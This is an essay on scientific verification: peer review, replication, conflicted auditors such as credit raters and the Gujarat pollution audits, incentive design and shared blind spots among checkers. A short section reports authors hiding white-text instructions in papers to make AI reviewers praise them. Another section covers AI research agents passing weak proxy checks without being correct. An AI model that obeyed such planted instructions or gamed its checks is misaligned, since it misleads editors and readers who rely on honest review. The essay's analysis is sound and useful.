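Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care who had unknowingly reviewed a paper in one of the *BMJ*'s tests, objected that such counts understate what reviewers notice. She had listed three fatal flaws, written that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to look for more if the editors wanted a fuller report. Three fatal flaws are enough for an editor to reject a paper, and the editors never asked for more.

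Her objection explains some of the low counts, but not those of the reviewers who did not reject the papers. They had no reason to stop early, yet Schroter and colleagues report that these reviewers found fewer errors than those who rejected them. The error reviewers noticed most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who rejected a paper spotted it, compared with less than 40% of the others.

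### What can be said for peer review

One defence of peer review is that reviewers disagree because editors choose people who know different things. A statistician and a soil engineer should notice different faults in the paper on flood walls. Suppose each of three reviewers finds 30% of the errors. If they all find the same ones, the editor learns of 30%. If they search independently and all errors are equally hard to find, the editor learns of 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If their expertise is so different that their findings never overlap, the editor learns of 90%.

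Some evidence fits this defence. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues analysed 134,991 reviews of grant applications at four Norwegian funders in *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026). They expected specialists chosen for their knowledge of the subject to agree more than general panel members, but the specialists disagreed slightly more. Only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement came from the stable habits of particular reviewers, such as harshness, while 55.2% had no identified source. That unexplained part could include differing expertise, but equally reviewers' moods. Grant reviewers also judge plans rather than finished work.

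Hesselberg and colleagues add that too much disagreement makes a verdict unreliable, even when the disagreement is well founded. They compare reviewers to a thermometer whose readings, taken moments apart, differ by 3°C. Reviewers' differing expertise is therefore a good defence of their conflicting reports, which an editor can combine, but a weaker defence of the final yes-or-no decision.

Defenders also argue that review improves papers. In 1994 Steven Goodman and colleagues compared 111 manuscripts at *Annals of Internal Medicine* before and after review and editing, and found mostly modest improvements on 33 of 34 measures of quality. The study couldn't separate the reviewers' contribution from the editors'. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes a later trial that added an extra review based on reporting guidelines. Its results suggested a small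 improvement but were inconclusive. In 2003 the Cochrane Collaboration, which assesses medical evidence, found little evidence that peer review ensures the quality of research. This mostly reflects a shortage of trials, since journals rarely publish randomly chosen papers without review.

The defence that review directs readers' attention has better support. One NeurIPS committee was more than three times as likely to accept a paper that the other committee accepted as one that it rejected. Since nobody can read all 9,122 papers, a reader with time for only a few does better with the accepted ones, but still has to check whether their results are correct.

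### When does polish pay better than truth?

Reviewers have limited time, and authors know it. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, model what follows when claims arrive faster than anyone can check them. Three quantities determine how much checking takes place:

- **R** is the number of claims that authors submit in a given period.
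- **C** is the cost of settling one claim. It rises if a check takes longer or if its result is less decisive.
- **B** is the total capacity for checking.

The pressure on reviewers is Λ = RC ÷ B, where R is the number of claims, C is the hours needed to check each claim, and B is the total hours reviewers have. If Λ is 1 or less, reviewers can check every claim. Otherwise they check a share q = 1/Λ. For example, a conference with 10,000 claims, eight hours of work per claim and 20,000 hours of reviewers' time has a pressure of 4, so reviewers check a quarter of the claims.

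Without a full check, reviewers rely on proxies such as benchmark scores or a technical-looking style. These give the paper's true value plus an error. Let r be the variance of that error divided by the variance of true value across papers. The correlation between scores and true value is then

ρ = 1 ÷ √(1 + (1 − q)²r).

With q = 1/4 and r = 1, the correlation is 0.80. If submissions double but reviewers' time stays the same, q falls to 1/8 and the correlation to 0.75. In the formula, every score combines checking and guesswork. If reviewers instead check a fraction q of the papers fully and the rest not at all, (1 − q) replaces (1 − q)², and the correlation is 0.76 at q = 1/4 and 0.73 at q = 1/8.

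The larger danger is how authors respond. In the model, an author puts a share e of their effort into getting the result right and the rest into looking good. The author's payoff is

f(e) + (1 − q)γ(1 − e),

where f(e) is the reward for sound work, with diminishing returns, and γ measures how well polish pays when nobody checks. The author shifts effort towards truth until a little more of it would earn no more than the same effort spent on polish. But if (1 − q)γ is at least as large as f′(0), the return on the very first bit of honest effort, the author does best to spend nothing on truth.

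Take f(e) = 2e − e², for which f′(0) = 2. The best share of effort to spend on truth is then:

| Share of claims checked | Polish pays modestly (γ = 1) | Polish pays well (γ = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| 1/2 | 75% | 25% |
| 1/4 | 63% | 0% |
| 1/8 | 56% | 0% |

In the middle column, the share never falls below half, even if reviewers check nothing. A shortage of checking therefore destroys honest effort only if polish is also easy and effective, and AI writing tools help to make it so. This condition does not depend on the accuracy of a conference's past decisions, so a conference could cross the threshold while its reputation is still excellent.

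You et al. call this collapse inevitable if submissions keep growing and imitation keeps getting easier while checking capacity stays the same. That conclusion is stronger than the model can support, because the model omits authors who care about being right and the damage to a career when someone later finds the error. They suggest ways to estimate the model's quantities at real conferences, but until someone does so, nobody knows how close any field is to the threshold.

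### More papers, and reviews written by AI

The number of claims is growing. Researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post papers on arXiv, usually before peer review, and volunteer moderators screen them. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that monthly submissions roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then roughly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support requests for staff and moderators.

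On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, as a stopgap while it improves its moderation. The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so large teams can take turns, as the blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out. Submissions rose again in October to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too short to judge the policy, since submissions might have risen further without it. In the model, a cap reduces R but adds no checking, and it restricts careful and careless authors alike.

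AI also writes some of the reviews. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language models had written or substantially altered 6.5% to 16.9% of the text in reviews at several AI conferences. In November 2025 Pangram Labs, which sells AI-detection software, examined about 76,000 reviews for ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. It classed 21% of them as entirely AI-generated, compared with about 1% of the submitted papers. Such software makes mistakes, and a paper that AI only helped to write is harder to classify.

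Some authors already try to manipulate AI reviewers. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 papers on arXiv with hidden instructions, for example in white text, for AI systems to review them favourably. This is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, and it works only when a reviewer gives the paper to an AI system.

An AI system that writes plausible reviews without testing anything produces more verdicts without any more checking. You et al. cite a 2025 study in which researchers inserted faulty reasoning into papers and automatic reviewers largely failed to react. Today's models are much stronger, but You et al. object mainly to the goal of imitating human reviews, whose scores already depend on proxies. They would rather have AI systems run an author's code, repeat experiments with different random starting values and look for mismatches between a paper and its software.

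Such tools would reduce the work of checking, as Lean has for mathematicians who write their proofs in code. They would help less where the evidence lies outside the computer. An AI system could repeat the engineer's calculations for the flood wall overnight, but someone would have to visit the riverbank to confirm that her soil samples were typical of the ground there.

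## When does science count a question as settled?

Suppose the engineer publishes her paper, and a second team then measures how far a finished stretch of wall leans at high tide. Her model predicts 2 centimetres and the team finds 5. The measurement alone doesn't show what is wrong. Her model may be at fault, but the soil samples may also have come from an unusually firm stretch of bank, the contractor may have used weak concrete, or the team's gauge may need adjusting.

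### Which assumption failed?

In the early twentieth century, the French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that a hypothesis H yields a prediction only together with other assumptions, A₁, A₂ and so on, about instruments and background conditions. If the prediction fails, logic shows only that at least one of H, A₁, A₂ … is false. In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point from physics to all knowledge, arguing that people could keep any belief "come what may" if they changed enough of their other beliefs.

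The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes two cases in which astronomers faced the same choice. When Uranus strayed from the orbit Newton's theory predicted, they kept the theory and proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also failed to fit, they again proposed an unknown planet, which they named Vulcan. Vulcan does not exist, and Mercury's orbit had no satisfactory explanation until Einstein replaced Newton's theory.

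Scientists are not choosing blindly, because they trust some assumptions more than others. Suppose the engineer is 90% sure of her model and 60% sure of the soil samples, and the two are independent. Suppose also that a lean of 5 centimetres is impossible if both are right, and equally likely in every other case. Three cases remain:

- The model is right and the samples are wrong: 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36.
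- The model is wrong and the samples are right: 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06.
- Both are wrong: 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04.

Her confidence in the model falls only to 0.36 ÷ 0.46, or 78%, while her confidence in the samples falls to 13%. Given the same evidence, a critic who started with her two initial figures reversed would blame the model. Fresh soil samples could bring the two people into agreement, but only if both trust the new samples.

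### Weber's gravitational waves

In 1969 the American physicist Joseph Weber announced that his detectors, large aluminium bars, had picked up gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. Six other experiments looked for the waves and found nothing. The sociologist Harry Collins used the dispute to illustrate what he called the experimenters' regress:

1. To find out whether detectable waves reach the Earth, physicists need a detector that works.
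2. To find out whether a detector works, they need to know whether it gives the correct result.
3. To know the correct result, they need to know whether detectable waves reach the Earth.

Some experiments don't have this problem. Collins also studied a scientist who struggled to copy a laser. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, he wrote that nobody ever doubted whether a given laser was working. Researchers had no comparable way to tell whether a wave detector was working.

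Physicists usually test an instrument by calibrating it with a known signal. Collins objected that an artificial pulse may not resemble a real gravitational wave, so an instrument that detects the pulse might still miss the wave. He also argued that the six experiments were not true replications of Weber's. In his view, physicists ended the dispute by negotiation, influenced by careers and the prospects for future work as well as by evidence.

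Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, disagrees in *Experiment in Physics* (1998), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry he co-wrote. Weber's critics shared their data and computer programs and confirmed one another's results. When they sent pulses of known energy into their detectors, their method of analysis found the pulses and Weber's did not. They also tried his method on their data, in case theirs had missed something, and still found no waves. Weber admitted that a programming error had created false matches between his two detectors. He had also reported matches between two detectors whose data turned out to have been recorded four hours apart.

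Franklin takes a side in this argument, but the errors he lists are good reasons to distrust Weber's result, whatever anyone's career interests were. He concedes that physicists applied no formal rule for rejecting a result, such as a maximum number of mistakes. Collins is therefore right that nothing forced a determined critic to give in, and Weber never did. Franklin also considers the case unusual in physics.

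Physicists rejected Weber's result within a few years of his announcement. In 2015, 46 years after the announcement, much more sensitive detectors that use lasers first recorded gravitational waves, which were far weaker than those he had claimed.

### How do experiments end?

In *How Experiments End* (1987), the historian Peter Galison argued that physicists stop looking for errors and publish when they believe their result would stand up in court. One of his cases is the 1970s discovery of weak neutral currents, in which subatomic particles interact without exchanging electric charge. A single photograph persuaded some members of one team, while others relied on how the events were spread through the detector. David Cline, who worked on a rival experiment, wrote, "At present I don't see how to make these effects go away."

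Experimenters may also stop looking for errors because they like the answer. Einstein and Wander de Haas measured a magnetic property of the electron, its gyromagnetic ratio, and stopped looking for errors when they got 1, the value their theory predicted. Because the measurement was important, other laboratories later repeated it many times and settled on a value close to 2.

Some fields use a numerical threshold. In the 1960s particle physicists usually accepted a bump in a graph as a new particle if it rose three standard deviations above the background. Chance alone produces such a bump at 0.27% of points, so a graph with 10,000 points would yield about 27 false particles. When critics pointed this out, physicists raised the threshold to four standard deviations, which cuts the expected number to 0.64. They now usually require five. A threshold gives a clear yes or no, but it only guards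 against chance, so a false signal from a faulty detector can still pass.

### How often do findings replicate?

Replication means repeating a study with new data to see whether its result holds. Some findings will fail even if every researcher is honest. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 10% are true. Their tests have 80% power, meaning that they detect a true effect 80% of the time, and a false positive rate of 5%:

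| | Hypotheses | Positive findings |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100 | 80 |
| False | 900 | 45 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **125** |

Only 80 of the 125 positive findings, or 64%, are true. If small samples reduce the power to 20%, the share falls to 20 out of 65, or 31%.

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reported replications of 100 studies from three psychology journals. The replication teams used the original materials where they could and asked the original researchers to comment on their plans. Statistically significant effects appeared in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the replications, and the average effect in the replications was half as large.

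The newest large project is SCORE, funded by the American defence research agency DARPA. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals. They found a significant effect in the original direction for 55.1% of the claims, or 49.3% when each paper counts once. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, on a scale where 1 is a perfect relationship.

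These rates depend on what counts as success. SCORE used 13 definitions, which gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. Both projects used these three:

| Definition of success | 2015 project | SCORE |
|---|---|---|
| The replication finds a significant effect in the same direction | 36% | 49.3% |
| The original effect lies within the replication's 95% confidence interval | 47% | 28.6% |
| The two studies combined show a significant effect | 68% | 74.8% |

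SCORE's findings held up better than the psychology studies by the first definition and worse by the second. Suppose an original study finds a correlation of 0.25, and a replication with 545 people finds 0.15, with a confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.23. The replication succeeds by the first definition because its interval excludes zero, but fails by the second because the interval also excludes 0.25. Combining each original study with its replication gives the highest success rates, partly because it counts the original evidence again. This is misleading if journals published the original only because its result was positive.

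A low replication rate does not show what went wrong either, which is Duhem's problem applied to a whole field. In the example with 1,000 hypotheses, replications that never missed a true effect would confirm the 80 true findings and about one false one, or 65% of the 125. SCORE's 49% would fit the example equally well if only about 5.4% of the tested hypotheses were true or if the false positive rate were nearly 10%, perhaps because researchers tried several analyses and reported the best. Some true effects may also be too small for the replications to detect.

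It can even be unclear whether a new study is a replication. Tyner and colleagues imagine repeating a 2009 American study that asked people about President Obama. The new study could ask about Obama, the current president or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on which features of the original mattered, and people who dislike the result can say that the replicators chose wrongly. Tyner and colleagues also warn that a single failed replication does not prove the original wrong, and that the original's interpretation may be wrong even if a replication succeeds, since both studies may share the same flaw.

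SCORE also checked papers without collecting new data. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. When researchers reran the original analysis for 143 papers, they got approximately the same result for 74% and precisely the same for 54%. In a separate test of 100 papers, at least five analysts per paper chose their own methods for the same data, and 74% of their analyses led to the original conclusion. The measures of credibility were only weakly related, so a paper that passes one check may well fail another.

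### Can markets predict which findings will hold?

Replications suit prediction markets because the replicators publish their criterion for success in advance and the result arrives within a year or two. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four projects in which researchers traded contracts that paid out if a finding replicated. If a price of at least half the payout counts as a forecast of success, the markets were right about 76 of 103 findings. Always forecasting failure would have been right about 52. Traders were too optimistic, since the average price implied that 63% of the findings would replicate and only 49% did.

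Later results are similar or weaker. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* reports that in SCORE, markets correctly predicted the outcomes of 73% of 37 replications, and structured group discussions 68%. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) found that traders expected 70% of 28 classic studies to replicate, but 57% did. They conclude that markets can complement replications but not replace them.

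Trading may add little to what the original statistics already show. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, researchers set each contract's opening price from the original study's P value, a measure of how surprising its data would be if there were no effect. The opening prices were right 76% of the time and the final prices 69%.

Machines have done worse. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that SCORE's three automated systems could not distinguish replicable claims from the rest. SCORE began in 2019, so this is weak evidence about current AI models. In a later contest, the *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, median accuracy rose from 51% in the first round to 63% in the second.

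### Agreeing on the test before seeing the result

Journals prefer positive results. When Tyner and colleagues examined every result in a sample of 200 papers, they estimated that 89.6% were statistically significant. Registered Reports, which the journal *Cortex* introduced in 2013, remove this preference by moving the decision to publish:

1. Authors submit their question, methods and planned analysis before they collect data.
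2. Reviewers ask for changes while the authors can still make them.
3. If the plan is good enough, the journal promises to publish the study whatever it finds.
4. After the study, reviewers check that the authors followed the plan.

In 2021, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. They found support for the first hypothesis in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. A gap this large suggests that the usual system hides many negative results, but it may overstate the problem, because many of the Registered Reports were replications and researchers may choose the format for ideas they already doubt. In another study that year, Courtney Soderberg and colleagues asked researchers to rate papers of both kinds, and Registered Reports scored higher on all 19 measures, including rigour. Authors had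 chosen which format to use, so the format may not have caused the whole difference.

Neither study tested whether findings from Registered Reports replicate more often. In 2023 four laboratories reported that replications of their own new findings succeeded 86% of the time, and credited this to practices such as large samples and plans registered in advance. The journal retracted their article in 2024, partly because they had not registered the analysis behind that claim.

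A Registered Report specifies in advance what will count as support for the hypothesis, much as a clinical trial may specify the conditions for stopping early. Either rule gives a clear result for one study, but later studies can still overturn its conclusion.

### Which checks are hardest to game?

In August 2026 Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, surveyed AI systems that carry out research with little human help. They rank scientific checks by soundness and by how hard it is for the system under test to pass without being correct:

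| Tier | Check | Where researchers use it |
|---|---|---|
| I | Formal proof checker | Theorem proving |
| II | Tests that run on a computer | Coding |
| III | Physical experiment or simulator | Automated laboratories |
| IV | Comparison with cited sources | Literature reviews |
| V | Proxy score, often from another model | Automatic loops that rerun experiments |
| VI | Expert human judgement | Work shared by people and AI |
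| VII | Agreement between AI agents, or their logs | Teams of agents |
| VIII | The model's own opinion | AI systems grading AI output |

Much of the research by AI agents relies on Tiers V to VIII, according to an assessment based on public papers on 24 working systems, mostly in computing. Of these systems, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run, and only 38% reported any check that their ideas were new. Nine systems could complete the cycle from hypothesis to test and back without human help. Seven of them only reran experiments mechanically, and an eighth had no outside check on its developers' claims. Physical measurements validated the ninth system's results, but it predates agents built on language models.

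The sample is small, and missing records do not show that a result is wrong. Ding and colleagues also report that their two coders agreed less often about autonomy and novelty checks than about released files. The figures are therefore better evidence that outsiders often can't verify these systems' results than they are for any exact percentage.

A tier also describes a check on only one claim, and a single project may make several claims. A robot laboratory's measurements can show that a reaction took place, but they do not test the agent's explanation of why. A high tier does not help if the check is not independent, as in the Atari experiment.

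Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Discovery Claims*, measured how much a single weak check can mislead. Their system designed RNA sequences meant to fold into 60 target shapes, revising each one to satisfy a program that predicts folding. The program approved designs for 43 of the targets. When the researchers required two other prediction programs to agree, only one of the 60 passed. All three programs rely on the same measurements of how RNA bonds behave, so even this test was not fully independent.

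More ideas will not help much if testing them stays slow. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect AI to make new hypotheses almost effortless to produce, while laboratories and patients for trials remain scarce. They note that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years. Fields where computers can check results will therefore probably advance faster than the rest.

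### Convergence without a date

Science corrects many of its mistakes, but nobody can predict when. Astronomers knew by 1859 that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory, and Einstein explained the discrepancy in 1915. The psychology studies in the 2015 project had appeared in 2008, and some of the papers in SCORE had been in print for 17 years before its results came out. Tyner and colleagues think whether one study replicated matters little in the long run, because evidence accumulates. This is reasonable for a field that can wait, but a council with a four-year term may have to decide about its walls while the evidence is still mixed.

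The council can use agreement between methods that would fail in different ways. The philosopher Ian Hacking gave the example of tiny dots that biologists saw in cells through several kinds of microscope. He argued that it would be a preposterous coincidence if instruments that work on different physical principles all produced the same false pattern. For the flood walls, the council could compare soil borings, satellite measurements of ground movement and a load test on a spare section. If all three suggest that the foundations are sound, a faulty gauge or an unlucky soil sample can't explain the agreement. If they disagree, the council knows where to look next, but it may have to set a height for the walls before anyone finds out which measurement was wrong.

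## What happens when the checker depends on those it checks?

The council on the tidal river can now compare several measurements of its foundations, but their agreement would mean much less if the contractor who built the walls had also hired the people who did the measuring. Checkers whose income depends on the people they check have a reason to be lenient. Even an honest check becomes less useful once people learn what it measures and neglect everything else. And several honest checkers can all miss the same fault.

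### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors paid for these ratings until the early 1970s, when the agencies began to charge the borrowers instead. One explanation is that photocopiers had made it easy for investors to copy ratings instead of buying them. A bank that disliked its grade could then take its next deal to another agency.

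The conflict of interest mattered a great deal for collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which banks build from a pool of loans or bonds and sell in slices. The senior slice loses money only after the junior slices have lost everything. Suppose a pool is worth £100 million and the agency's model allows an AAA grade for the most senior £70 million. The pool can then lose £30 million before AAA investors lose anything. If the agency raises the AAA slice to £80 million, the bank can sell more of the pool at a high price, but the junior slices can absorb only £20 million of losses. A loss of £25 million would then cost AAA investors £5 million.

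Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs and found that a leading rating agency often made the AAA slice larger than its main model implied. The increases were largest where the model allowed the smallest AAA slice, and the likely reasons for departing from the model did not explain them well. CDOs with larger increases later suffered worse downgrades, a pattern there would be no reason to expect if analysts had been correcting the model with better information.

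Other comparisons suggest that business interests affected the grades. In 2011, Griffin and Tang found that one agency's team for monitoring existing CDOs judged them more accurately than its team for rating new ones. By the monitoring team's procedures, about a fifth of the CDOs had at least one AAA slice that did not deserve the grade. The same year, Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one that borrowers paid and one that investors paid. The gap was wider where the agency that borrowers paid seemed to have more business at stake.

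None of these studies is an experiment. Payment was also not the only problem. The agencies' models underestimated how many mortgages could default at once, and an agency with no conflict of interest could have made the same mistake.

### The Gujarat trial

In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, researchers changed who chose and paid pollution auditors and measured the effects. Since 1996 the state's High Court had required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant in the trial's category hired a private auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. An audit firm could serve the same plant for no more than three consecutive years, and the board could withdraw its licence for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit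 of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the board in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, and a lottery placed about half of them under new rules:

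1. The researchers assigned an auditor at random, whom the plant could not refuse or dismiss.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditors' readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

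Near the end of the trial, the colleges also re-checked plants under the old rules. Their readings of particulates (fine dust and soot) from boilers show how the auditors had been cheating:

| Particulate readings just below the legal limit (75–100% of it) | Auditors | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, while re-checks showed that 59% did. By reporting a reading just below the limit, an auditor could pass a plant without making it look suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%.

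Many audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the same firm reported more violations at plants under the new rules, so more honest auditors joining the new system can't explain this improvement. The remaining gap between 39% and 14% suggests that some false reporting persisted.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to detect. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

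The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the most from an accurate report. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases when it found a plant polluting at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% when the plant was less than 50% above the limit. Truthful audits therefore reduced pollution mainly where the regulator was willing to act on them.

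The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that each makes up for a weakness in the others. Without re-checks, auditors could keep the higher fee and still invent their readings, and without random assignment, plants could keep looking for a lenient auditor. Reported pollution jumped at plants under the new rules just when pay for accuracy began, which suggests this change had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, but they call these figures "far from definitive".

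The gain was large partly because the old system was so bad, and a better-run audit market would have less room for improvement. The trial also lasted only two years. Over a longer period, the colleges might have started to collude with the auditors, and then somebody would have had to check the colleges too.

Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, and plants pay a fixed fee. India's national rules of August 2025 also assign auditors at random, but Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* points out two weaknesses. If an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails, which is a problem when the government owns the plant. The rules also don't require anyone to publish the audits, so outsiders can't confirm the results.

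### When a bonus draws effort away

An incorruptible checker can still do harm by measuring only part of a job. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give the example of paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to neglect curiosity and clear writing, which the tests don't measure. Teachers may also cheat, as one in South Carolina did in 1989 when she gave her pupils the answers to a statewide test on which her own rating depended.

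The model shows when the opponents are right, and so explains one way that Goodhart's law takes effect. Suppose the city's contractor divides effort between the height of a wall, which the council can measure, and its foundations, which it can't. The council pays a fixed sum plus a bonus α for each unit of measured effort on height. The contractor's cost of effort is C, and the benefit to the city is B. Subscripts 1 and 2 stand for height and foundations, so B₁ is the value to the city of a little more work on height. If the contractor does some of both tasks, the best bonus is

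α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

The top line gives the net value of one more unit of work on height:

1. The contractor earns nothing extra for foundations, and so works on them only until further work would be a burden. At that point the cost of a little more foundation work, C₂, is zero.
2. One more unit of work on height raises C₂ by C₁₂, because the contractor is now more tired or has less time.
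3. To bring C₂ back to zero, the contractor does C₁₂/C₂₂ fewer units of foundation work, each worth B₂ to the city.

The bottom line reduces the bonus if the contractor dislikes risk (r) and the measurement is noisy (σ²). Ignoring risk, and supposing that a unit of either kind of work is worth £10 to the city, the best bonus is:

| Effect of one more unit of work on height | Best bonus |
|---|---|
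| Half a unit more work on foundations | £15 |
| No effect on foundations | £10 |
| Half a unit less work on foundations | £5 |
| 0.9 units less work on foundations | £1 |

The best bonus for height depends on whether the two tasks compete for the same effort. If they help each other, for example because digging deep makes it easier to build high, the council should offer a larger bonus than it would if it cared only about height. If every hour spent on height is an hour less for foundations, any bonus draws all the effort to height. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that in this case, if a wall without foundations is worthless, a fixed wage is best even when the council can measure height perfectly.

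A fixed wage works in the model because people will do some work without a bonus and divide it among tasks as their employer asks. That may be true of a teacher who likes teaching. It is less plausible for a contractor who saves £300 a metre by laying shallow foundations, so the council would still need someone to inspect them.

Pay in the fast-food industry fits the model. McDonald's and Burger King franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales revenue, while managers of company-owned branches typically receive no bonus for sales or profits. Franchisees also gain if their branch becomes more valuable, so they have a reason to maintain it while pursuing sales. A manager with a large sales bonus might let the branch run down. This comparison doesn't prove the model right, since franchisees may differ from managers in other ways.

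The accuracy bonus in Gujarat may have had a similar side effect. Auditors also had to recommend ways for plants to reduce pollution, but the bonus depended only on their readings. They could have put more work into measuring and less into advice without the re-checks detecting it.

### Can auditing become a ritual?

For years, Gujarat's pollution board hardly used the audit reports it received. Manufacturers complained that this made the audit scheme pointless and went to court to end it. In 2010 the High Court kept the scheme but ordered the board to act on the reports, so that the data would not "collect dust in the archives" (Harvard Kennedy School teaching case, 2016).

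The accounting scholar Michael Power described audits of this kind in *The Audit Society* (1997), which traced how auditing in Britain and North America had spread since the early 1980s from company accounts to hospitals, teaching and the environment. Auditors often can't judge such work directly, so they check whether the organisation has a system for controlling it. An auditor of the flood walls might confirm that the contractor has a signed procedure for testing concrete, without testing any concrete. The contractor then puts effort into the paperwork, and the audit reassures the council whether or not the walls are sound.

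Power also argued that failures tend to lead to more auditing rather than to doubts about it. The anthropologists Cris Shore and Susan Wright make a similar complaint about market-style management of public services in CaMP Anthropology's *Cris Shore and Susan Wright discuss their book, Audit Culture* (2026). They say that people usually blame its failures on the workers or on too little competition and then demand more of the same reforms, which makes the approach "impervious to its own failures".

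In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) discusses three criticisms of his argument: that he relied too heavily on Britain, tended to select cases in which auditing had gone wrong, and did not explain what keeps useless audits going. The second criticism is especially serious. Someone who studies only collapsed walls may find that every one had passed an inspection, but this doesn't show that inspections are useless, because inspectors may have prevented many other collapses.

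The Gujarat trial avoids this problem because it compared similar plants under two sets of rules. It also suggests one answer to the third criticism. The board ignored the reports because they were unreliable, and auditors had little reason to make them reliable while the board ignored them. Each was responding sensibly to the other, so the ritual could have continued indefinitely, but it ended when the rules changed. This is evidence against any claim that auditing must become a ritual.

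### Three checks with one blind spot

Any one inspection can fail, so the council might order three. Suppose each misses 30% of unsound walls. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss an unsound wall is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%.

Now suppose that 10% of unsound walls have a fault that none of the three can detect, perhaps because all the inspectors use the same out-of-date map of the riverbed. Each inspection still misses 30% overall, so it must miss a share m of the other 90%, where

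0.1 + 0.9m = 0.3, which gives m = 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or about 22.2%.

If the inspections are independent apart from the shared map, the share of unsound walls that pass all three is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.222³ = 0.1 + 0.0099, or about 11%.

That is four times as many as with independent inspections. More inspections of the same kind hardly help:

| Number of inspections | Unsound walls that pass, if independent | With the shared blind spot |
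|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 11.0% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 10.05% |

The council would do better to add a different kind of check. A fourth inspection with the same map would reduce the share of unsound walls that pass from 11% to 10.2%. An inspection that also misses 30%, but for unrelated reasons, would reduce it to 3.3%. Even a check that misses 60% would reduce it to 6.6%, if its errors were unrelated to the others'.

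To discover the blind spot, the council would have to give all the inspectors the same walls with known faults and count the faults that every inspector misses. Testing each inspector separately would not reveal it, because each misses 30% of the faults whether or not they share a blind spot. Out of 100 faults, the council should expect all the inspectors to miss about 3 if they are independent and 11 if they share the blind spot. This works only if the people who plant the faults think to include the kind that the map hides.

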